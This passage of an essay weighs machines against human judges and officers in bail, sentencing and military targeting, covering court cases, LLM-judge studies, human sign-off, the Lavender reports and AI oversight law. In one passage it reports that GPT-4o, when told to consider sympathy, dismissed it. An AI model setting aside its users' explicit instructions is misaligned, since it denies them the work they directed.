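Some people will still think that being judged by a machine is a wrong in itself. In New York, they can compare that wrong with time in jail. For every 1,000 defendants, the algorithm could have kept about 117 more people out of jail with no increase in missed court dates. At about two months each, that is roughly 7,000 days in jail, or a week per defendant. Refusing the algorithm would make sense only if having a machine decide were at least as bad for each defendant as a week in jail. The comparison is rough, because the algorithm would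 also jail some people whom judges release, and those people would have a stronger complaint than the other defendants. In Dane County, letting the score decide would have led to more needless bail orders, so there is no benefit to weigh against dignity.

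## Sentencing: equal treatment and the claim to a human judge

A court that releases a defendant on bail later finds out whether he came back for trial, but if a judge sentences a burglar to four years in prison, no later event can show that he deserved only three. Sentencing does involve some prediction, since judges often give longer terms to people they expect to offend again. But a sentence is also supposed to be what the offender deserves, so nobody can measure how accurately human judges sentence and use that as a baseline for machines. People who think machines would sentence more fairly therefore mostly mean that machines would be more consistent in giving similar sentences for similar crimes.

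Sentencing by predicted risk can also conflict with sentencing by desert. A 19-year-old burglar is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old one, but many people think he deserves less punishment because he is less mature. His age raises his risk score, although a judge may treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided how judges may use risk scores in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial score that ProPublica examined in Florida, rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its method secret, and that using the score meant judging him by what other people had done.

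The court upheld the sentence, finding that the judge had other reasons for it. But it ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings, including that scores describe groups and not individuals. The limit on using scores makes sense if a sentence should reflect what the offender did, but it is hard to enforce because a judge who has read that a man is dangerous may not know whether this affected the sentence length.

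### How much depends on the judge

The Leiden Law Blog post *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* describes how sentences differ between courts, between judges, and within the decisions of a single judge, who may punish black men more severely than white women. The differences between judges can be very large. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported the sentences that 50 federal judges in and around New York chose after receiving the same case files. For one extortionist, the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years and no fine. In a 1981 survey, 208 federal judges unanimously chose prison in only three of 16 hypothetical cases.

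Extreme answers exaggerate how much judges usually differ. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith compared the real sentences given by federal judges who received cases at random. Before national sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. Afterwards they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. These averages miss some disagreement, because a judge who is harsh on drug dealers can have the same average as one who is harsh on fraudsters. Still, the drop suggests that written rules can reduce variation without a machine.

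### What consistency is worth

Suppose two men commit almost identical robberies. One judge gives the first man three years, and another gives the second man seven. A machine would give each of them five, which makes their treatment equal but leaves the total time in prison at ten years. An offender who doesn't yet know which judge he will get can therefore ask for a human without expecting a longer sentence. Refusing a machine that is only more consistent does much less harm than refusing one that would save 20 civilians.

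The state must still justify a punishment to the person who suffers it, and the fact that a different judge was on duty can't justify the second man's four additional years. If five years is the right sentence, he also spends two more years in prison than he deserves. Someone who thinks punishing too much is worse than punishing too little has good reason to prefer the machine.

But if three years is the right sentence, the machine replaces one correct sentence and one that is four years too long with two that are each two years too long. In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues that even if machine learning reduced differences between judges, more uniformity wouldn't necessarily be better if what matters is that punishments are proportionate. A machine that learns from past sentences will also learn any harshness that judges share.

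The same problem affects a study of language models, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026). Every model tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence but concludes that the models are closer to any plausible one, which doesn't follow. Suppose four judges choose two, four, six and eight years, an average of five, and a model's sentence is five and a half. If two years is correct, the model is off by three and a half years and the judges by an average of three.

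Consistent machines can have their own biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige influenced language models less than it influences people. But the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect than people do, which is a tendency to think better of someone's character because they were wronged.

The legal theorist Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare sentencing machines with existing courts, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that we need to know the ideal to tell whether a change is an improvement. Ryberg's position is closer to this reply. He argues in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* (2025) that plausible criteria for comparing judges with algorithms depend on a theory of how to distribute punishment, which philosophers haven't sufficiently developed.

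Ryberg is right that we need a complete theory of punishment to say how many years a robbery deserves. But we don't need one to recognise some bad reasons for a longer sentence, such as the offender's race or the judge's mood. If a machine removed these influences without changing the average sentence, Chiao could fairly call that an improvement.

### Judges who felt sympathy and models that followed the rules

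Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal question). Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. The opposite was true of GPT-4o and of law students in the same experiment.

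Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their paper, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

They conclude that GPT-4o was the worse judge. They say it decided like a student, and that students presumably make worse judges than professionals do. They also argue that departing from rules is a strength when following them would produce bad outcomes. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton and the law professor Nancy Rapoport quote that last argument in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025).

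This is weak evidence that the judges were wise, because experience can teach people to trust their first impressions as well as to exercise good judgement. The judges treated defendants differently although the conduct and the law were the same, and a sentencing machine is supposed to remove that kind of inequality. The result also has limited bearing on sentencing, because the appeal was about a conviction. Sentencing law usually requires judges to consider an offender's character and circumstances, so a machine that followed the rules would have to consider them too.

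Newer experiments have found the same pattern. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture that Posner gave in April 2026. In one test, judges deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. But models can also disregard the law when told to decide by justice alone. Sentencing requires both law and justice, so a model that can follow only one at a time would be a poor sentencer, however consistent it was.

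### When a court chose individual attention over uniformity

In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then used it, largely because juries imposed it erratically. North Carolina responded by making death the mandatory sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson, who had stayed in the car while others robbed a shop and killed the cashier, received a death sentence. One of the men who went inside made a deal with prosecutors and went to prison instead.

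In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's mandatory death penalty for first-degree murder by five votes to four. The lead opinion rejected this uniform sentence, holding that respect for humanity requires a court to consider an offender's character and record, and the circumstances of the crime, before sentencing him to death. It objected that the law treated people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

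Critics of sentencing machines can cite this reasoning, but humans had tried and sentenced Woodson. North Carolina's law didn't let them consider his individual circumstances, and a machine could consider many more facts about him than the law allowed. A simple points score would still fail the court's test, because it leaves out anything its designers didn't expect. A language model that read everything Woodson's lawyer submitted might pass, if it gave those facts appropriate weight. So this part of *Woodson* mostly requires better decisions, and doesn't by itself require a human to make them.

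Considering more facts also makes consistency harder to check. A court that compares offenders only by crime and criminal record will find many similar cases, but once it adds childhood, health, remorse and family, hardly any two will be alike. Justice Harry Blackmun concluded in 1994 that the Supreme Court couldn't achieve both consistency and individual consideration in death penalty cases, and stopped voting to uphold death sentences.

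*Woodson* doesn't establish how much unjust punishment a court should accept for the sake of respect. The ruling spared prisoners' lives, so the court didn't have to choose between respect and saving lives. The court also relied on the difference between death and prison, and in 1991 it refused to extend the rule to a man serving a mandatory life sentence for possessing cocaine.

### Being heard by someone who can answer

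An offender may want to explain himself to someone who can be persuaded. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, trace this idea to two legal philosophers. Lon Fuller thought that courts are distinctive because the people affected can present evidence and arguments for a decision in their favour. Jeremy Waldron holds that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them.

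Listening can change a judge's ruling. Norton told Rapoport that she often expects to rule one way and rules the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. A language model's answer can also change in response to an argument, and a court can test whether good arguments change it more often than bad ones. Someone who still objects to a machine judge must think that the offender is owed a listener who understands what prison would mean to him, even if that understanding wouldn't affect his sentence.

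Chen and colleagues tested how much a hearing matters to the public. In 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man seeking a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost every time. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision-maker reached the result. At the algorithm's hearing, a computer transcribed the man's speech and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. In 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

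Respondents rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each change affected the average rating.

| Change to the story | First study | Second study |
|---|---:|---:|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow how the decision was reached | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second study, an algorithm with both a hearing and an understandable decision seemed about as fair as a human with neither. That helps a court that currently decides cases on paper, but the algorithm still seemed less fair than a judge who holds a hearing and explains the result. The hearing improved ratings of humans and algorithms by similar amounts, so it didn't clearly change the gap between them.

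Chen and colleagues estimated why people thought the algorithm was less fair. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for about 29% of the difference in perceived fairness, doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, the belief that it didn't understand John's perspective for 12%, and the feeling that he had no voice for only 2%. These estimates rest on a strong assumption that the data can't confirm, but they suggest that many respondents' objections depended on the algorithm's accuracy, even though the stories described both decision-makers as highly competent.

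Chen and colleagues expect the gap to shrink where algorithms can be shown to be more accurate, but this can't be shown for the part of a sentence that depends on what the offender deserves. Respondents were also imagining somebody else's case, and what seems fair to them may not be fair. For example, a court could raise its fairness ratings by letting offenders speak to a machine that ignored every word, even though this would insult them.

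A judge can also give reasons. Posner doubts that the reasons a language model gives are what produced its decision, and he prefers a human even in a case close enough to settle by coin toss, "so we can argue about it". Yet he also describes a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they make them. Chiao asks in *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* whether human judges are more transparent than algorithms, and Posner's account of judging suggests that they may not be. But people can question a judge, criticise her and appeal against her reasoning, even if that reasoning didn't produce her decision. A court that used a machine would need to give people the same ways to challenge its decisions.

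### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that another jury could one day try her. They think this gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. Machines do not risk prison, so they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their objection does not depend on accuracy, because they would keep some decisions in human hands even if machines produced better results in every way.

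Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends by other means. One such end is presumably to stop people from imposing punishments they would never accept themselves. A sentencing machine could serve this end if the politicians who approved its rules would also be sentenced by it if they broke the law.

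The argument also applies better to jurors than to judges. A well-paid judge could in principle go to prison for stealing baby milk, but she has little reason to fear it. If that remote possibility is enough, the voters and politicians who adopt a machine face it too. If judges must share the offender's real prospects, few judges qualify.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. The claim about automation is plausible if mercy means a free decision to punish someone less than the law allows. An engineer could program a machine to give dying people shorter sentences, but it would then be following a rule. But going home is what matters to the dying prisoner, and a rule would send home everyone in his condition, not just those whose judges felt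 pity. Judges may also more readily pity people who remind them of their own children. Mercy is a good reason to let someone shorten a machine's sentence, but not to let judges lengthen it.

### Punishment as censure

A fine and a tax can take the same amount of money, but only the fine condemns the person who pays it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that this condemnation is part of what distinguishes punishment from other penalties. If so, a sentence expresses that the offender did wrong, and its length indicates how wrong. A machine can't condemn anyone, even if it issues the sentence. On this view, an offender sentenced only by a machine can spend years in prison without anyone having held him to account as a person who could have acted better.

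This would be an expressive wrong even if the sentence were exactly right. The philosopher Isaac Taylor has defended an argument of this kind, based on how a court reaches a sentence and not just on the result. Ryberg finds the argument unconvincing.

One reason to agree with Ryberg is that people condemn an offender before anyone sets his sentence. Legislators make his act a crime, and a jury or judge finds him guilty. A judge can also tell him in open court what he did to his victim, even if software chose the number of years. Judges already do something similar when a mandatory minimum leaves them no choice, and the offender can hardly doubt that the state condemns him.

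A defender of the censure argument can reply that a judge who doesn't know why the machine set the sentence at five years instead of four can't sincerely tell the offender that his crime deserves five. That is a good reason to require sentences that judges can explain. But people also struggle to explain why a robbery deserves five years instead of four, and two judges who disagree can both sound sincere. If a machine would spare someone two undeserved years, making him serve them so that a judge can condemn him in her own words seems a poor way to respect him.

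Whether an offender may choose to be sentenced by a machine depends on who is owed a human judge. If the offender is owed a hearing, he could presumably waive it, as American defendants can often waive a jury. If a community owes censure to victims or to itself, his consent isn't enough. Offenders given the choice would also pick whichever sentencer they expected to be more lenient, so average sentences would probably fall.

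## Human sign-off on machine judgments

An army or a court might hope to both save lives and preserve dignity by having a machine recommend and a person decide. Under this arrangement, called human sign-off, the machine's recommendation takes effect only if the person approves it. If the person decides against it, that is an override.

If the officer who signs off on the machine's judgments approves all of them, the army keeps the machine's accuracy, but her approval seems to be a formality. If she often overrides the machine, the decision is really hers, but she may bring back the human errors that the machine had removed.

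### What overrides cost

In the 1,000-strike example, humans would wrongly kill 50 civilians and the machine 30. Suppose the machine proposes every target and officers replace a fifth of its proposals with targets of their own. If those 200 cases are typical and the officers make mistakes at the usual human rate, the 800 strikes they approve will wrongly kill 24 civilians and the 200 they choose themselves will wrongly kill 10. That makes 34 deaths, compared with 30 if they had approved every proposal.

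Sign-off may be worth requiring despite the lives lost. It would lead to 4 more deaths, whereas refusing the machine would lead to 20, so the break-even weight falls from 1/50 of a life to 1/250. Someone who thinks selection by machine is a real but minor wrong could therefore accept the machine and still insist on sign-off.

The figure of 34 is based on the assumption that the overridden cases are typical, but officers override when something looks wrong to them, and they may be good or bad at spotting errors. The result depends on whether the officers or the machine would make more mistakes in those 200 cases.

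| The 200 cases officers override (invented figures) | Machine would wrongly kill | Officers wrongly kill | Total over 1,000 strikes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical cases | 6 | 10 | 34 |
| Cases the machine finds hard | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Cases the machine always gets right | 0 | 10 | 40 |

If the hard cases are just as hard for people, and the officers wrongly kill 20 as well, the total stays at 30.

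An officer who could cancel attacks but not choose new targets would never add a wrongful death. Cancelling 200 typical attacks would reduce wrongful deaths from 30 to 24. But if each mistaken strike kills one civilian, 194 of those attacks would have hit the right target, so the army would save civilians mostly by fighting less.

Human sign-off can be more than a formality even if the human always agrees with the machine, contrary to the other half of the dilemma. In 2004, after reports that a machine had been signing letters of condolence to the families of dead soldiers, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, admitted that he had not personally signed every letter. Some families were hurt, although the wording would have been the same if he had. A signature mattered to them as evidence that someone had thought about their son. Similarly, an officer who studies each target and agrees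 every time has still given each one her attention, provided she would have objected to a wrong one.

Unless the machine is flawless, an officer who can recognise wrong targets will sometimes find one. The best hope for sign-off is therefore a careful reviewer who rarely intervenes and is usually right when she does.

### How well judges use the power to override

The best evidence about such reviewers comes from bail decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. Because of the overrides, 24 more of every 1,000 released defendants missed court or were arrested again than under an algorithm that released the same number of people.

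Judges varied widely around this average. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done at limiting misconduct by released defendants, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and their overrides were also fairer.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they said they considered defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, jailing more unrelated low-risk defendants.

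This suggests that a reviewer helps when she has relevant information the machine lacks. A bail judge, for example, can learn that a defendant has just found a place in a drug treatment programme. An officer who looks at the same drone footage as the software has less to add, though she might know that a wedding is taking place in the village that day.

A court could let only the best judges override the algorithm, but it would have to identify them by tracking what happened after each judge's overrides. Their experience, politics and demographics were much the same as those of the other judges, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. Taking the power to override from nine judges in ten would protect the public, but if every defendant is owed a judge with real authority, it would deny most defendants one. Training the weaker judges would avoid that problem, if it worked.

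Sign-off also assumes that the person forms her own opinion. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. A judge who releases a man who then commits a robbery is in less trouble if the algorithm recommended release.

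Targeting officers could feel similar pressure. An officer who rejects a proposed target will have to explain her decision if the man kills someone the next day, whereas one who approves a mistaken target can say that the software proposed it. Her approval is then weak evidence that the target is lawful, because she might have approved an unlawful one too. An army could reduce this effect by making her record her own view before she sees the machine's assessment.

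People and algorithms often work poorly together in other fields too. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 studies that compared people alone, algorithms alone, and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16. In Dane County, seeing the risk score likewise did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes.

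But McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an online experiment in which people advised by one algorithm did better than people on their own and better than any of the algorithms on its own. Each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with advice from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed to change people's minds only where they were unsure. Hiring imaginary workers is very different from choosing targets, but the result shows that keeping a human in the decision doesn't always mean giving up accuracy.

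### Other ways to divide the work

Approving each case is the most familiar design. Others give people less to do, or reverse the roles of person and machine.

| Design | Does a person consider this target? | Can a person show mercy? | What determines how many civilians die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Yes, given enough time | Yes | Whether overrides are better than the machine |
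| The machine sends uncertain cases to a person | Only if the machine is unsure | Only if the machine is unsure | Whether people do better in those cases |
| People set rules and the machine applies them | No | No | How accurate the machine is |
| A person chooses and the machine can only block | Yes | Yes | How many human mistakes it catches |

Genuine human approval of each attack answers most of the dignity claims, because someone considers the target as an individual, understands what killing him means and can let him live. It also preserves the soldier's freedom to refuse. For planned strikes, spending an hour reviewing each of the 1,000 targets would occupy 25 officers for a week, which would cost little compared with the missiles. Such approval is impossible against an incoming missile, but the dignity objection hardly arises in that case.

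Sending only uncertain cases to people saves time, but it can increase the number of fatal mistakes. Suppose the machine flags 100 of the 1,000 targets as uncertain and would make 15 of its 30 fatal mistakes among them. If officers would make only 8 in those cases, the total falls to 23. If poor visibility impairs people's judgments even more than the machine's, and they would make 20, the total rises to 35. An army therefore has to test its officers on the kinds of cases the machine flags, because their average record doesn't establish whether they would make fewer mistakes than the machine there.

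This design also leaves 900 targets without any human attention, and Heyns would say that the machine still treats those people as objects. The design does better on Birnbacher's view that only civilians' dignity is at stake, because the people the machine is most likely to mistake for fighters get a human's attention.

With an ordinary autonomous weapon, people do their thinking beforehand, when they set the rules that the machine will apply. War on the Rocks defends this kind of control, arguing that talk of a human "in the loop" implies constant oversight that even many existing weapons lack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version for AI systems in general, which would tie each system to a legally responsible person and check its actions against written rules as it acts. That would help establish who answers for a death. Zając would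 accept it as long as the people who wrote the rules appreciated the value of life, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the target is owed a decision about him in particular.

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott reverse the roles in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020). A human chooses the target, and the weapon can only call off the attack. It might do so after detecting a red cross on a roof or a soldier surrendering. Scholz and Galliott call this "minimally-just" AI, and contrast it with a more ambitious machine that would make the full range of ethical judgements in war by itself.

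A blocking machine avoids nearly all the dignity objections, because it never selects anyone to be killed. It may spare people because of a sensor reading, but few would object to that. It could also save more lives than the autonomous weapon. If humans would wrongly kill 50 civilians and the autonomous weapon 30, a blocking machine would do better than the weapon by preventing more than 20 of the 50 deaths.

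Whether it could stop that many depends on what it can recognise. Red crosses and raised hands are relatively easy to recognise, but most mistaken killings probably have another cause, such as an officer taking a farmer for a scout. To prevent those, the machine would have to distinguish civilians from fighters about as well as an autonomous weapon would. A simpler version is still worth having, because a weapon that checked a list of protected buildings might not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan. The charity had given American forces the hospital's coordinates.

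The machine would sometimes block lawful attacks too. Enemies could paint red crosses on ammunition stores, and a soldier under fire could die because her weapon misclassified her attacker as a civilian. The army could let her override the block, but a milder form of the dilemma would remain, because frightened or angry soldiers may override the machine when it is right. Allowing overrides only in self-defence and reviewing each one afterwards seems a reasonable compromise.

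### Lavender and the 20-second check

Reports about an Israeli system called Lavender describe human approval as little more than a formality. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects in the first weeks of the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023.

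The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. One said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers also said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants.

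At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Checking that the target is a man catches a mistake only if the software has picked a woman or the strike would hit one. It does not protect a male civilian whom the software has confused with a fighter of the same name. On this account, sign-off neither corrected the typical mistake nor gave the target the consideration that people who raise the dignity objection say he is owed.

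The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure may skip checks that their orders require. Six anonymous sources can't establish how common this was, and the military's description of its rules doesn't show that officers followed them. Counting overrides wouldn't resolve the question either, because even a careful officer would seldom override an accurate machine.

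Airports have a better test. They occasionally add the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag to check whether security staff are paying attention. An army could likewise add files on known civilians to its officers' queue and count how many they reject. If the officers approve nearly all of these files, the machine is selecting the people to be killed, even if the army's rules require a human to decide.

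One of Abraham's sources preferred the machine because everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, whereas the machine "did it coldly". This supports Heller's worry about angry soldiers and is a reason to use a good machine, but it doesn't help justify approving the machine's targets in 20 seconds.

### European rules and Green's criticism

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. It makes exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and people who explicitly consent, but it requires safeguards. Someone who consented, for example, can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

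If any human involvement were enough to avoid Article 22, a bank could have an employee approve every automated decision without reviewing it. European data protection authorities therefore say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by ruling that a company producing credit scores was itself making automated decisions if lenders relied heavily on the scores.

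The GDPR doesn't cover criminal prosecutions or war. A separate EU directive on police and criminal justice forbids purely automated decisions that harm someone, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene. A country could therefore let an algorithm make some criminal justice decisions and provide human intervention afterwards.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include some tools for police and judges, to be designed so that a person overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and justice, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Act exempts systems used exclusively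 for military purposes.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that rules like these often fail because people are mostly unable to do the job they are given. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argued that oversight does harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe, which lets the agency keep using it and blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

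Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The bail evidence mostly supports Green, since nine judges in ten made things worse by overriding the machine. But the other tenth show that oversight can work, and his proposal would let a court keep it if the evidence was good. Sign-off may hide the fact that a machine is worse than people, but when the machine is better, the danger is that sign-off causes deaths while everyone assumes it saves lives. An agency that values sign-off for dignity's sake should say so and publish how many deaths it expects overrides to cause.

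### What the US directive leaves open

The American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities of the old one.

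The directive's ambiguous wording fits several designs. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reads the directive as requiring that commanders and operators can understand, intervene in and override a system. War on the Rocks stresses that it bans no type of autonomous weapon, and that a human can exercise judgement by authorising force before the weapon is launched. On that reading, an army could follow the directive without anyone considering a particular target.

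The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that draws up a list of people for others to bomb could arguably fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system. That would be sensible, because the Lavender reports suggest that most of the choice of targets can happen before anyone touches a weapon.

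In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A commander can do both without approving any strike. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for the department to revise its definitions.

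A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in the same month as the order would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define it more fully. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but would not require a person to approve each conventional strike.

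The records may be the most useful part, because investigators could use them to compare the machine's proposals with the operators' decisions and find out whether the overrides had saved anyone. The bill assigns testing of these systems to the department's operational test office, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

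International law has no specific rule on how much control a human must keep over an autonomous weapon. Countries have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Before the conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference nevertheless ended with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reports. That extends the talks for two years without a mandate to negotiate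 a treaty.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the verb changed on the last night, as supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. At about two in the morning the draft still promised to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three both phrases were gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, says the resulting process gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

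Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines and cluster munitions after talks under the same convention stalled. Russia and the United States never joined either of those treaties and might well stay out of this one, but it could still bind many other armies. If the treaty only required human approval of every attack, a 20-second check would satisfy it. To rule that out, it would have to require that the person approving an attack has enough time and information to reject a wrong target, and that armies regularly test whether their officers do reject wrong targets.
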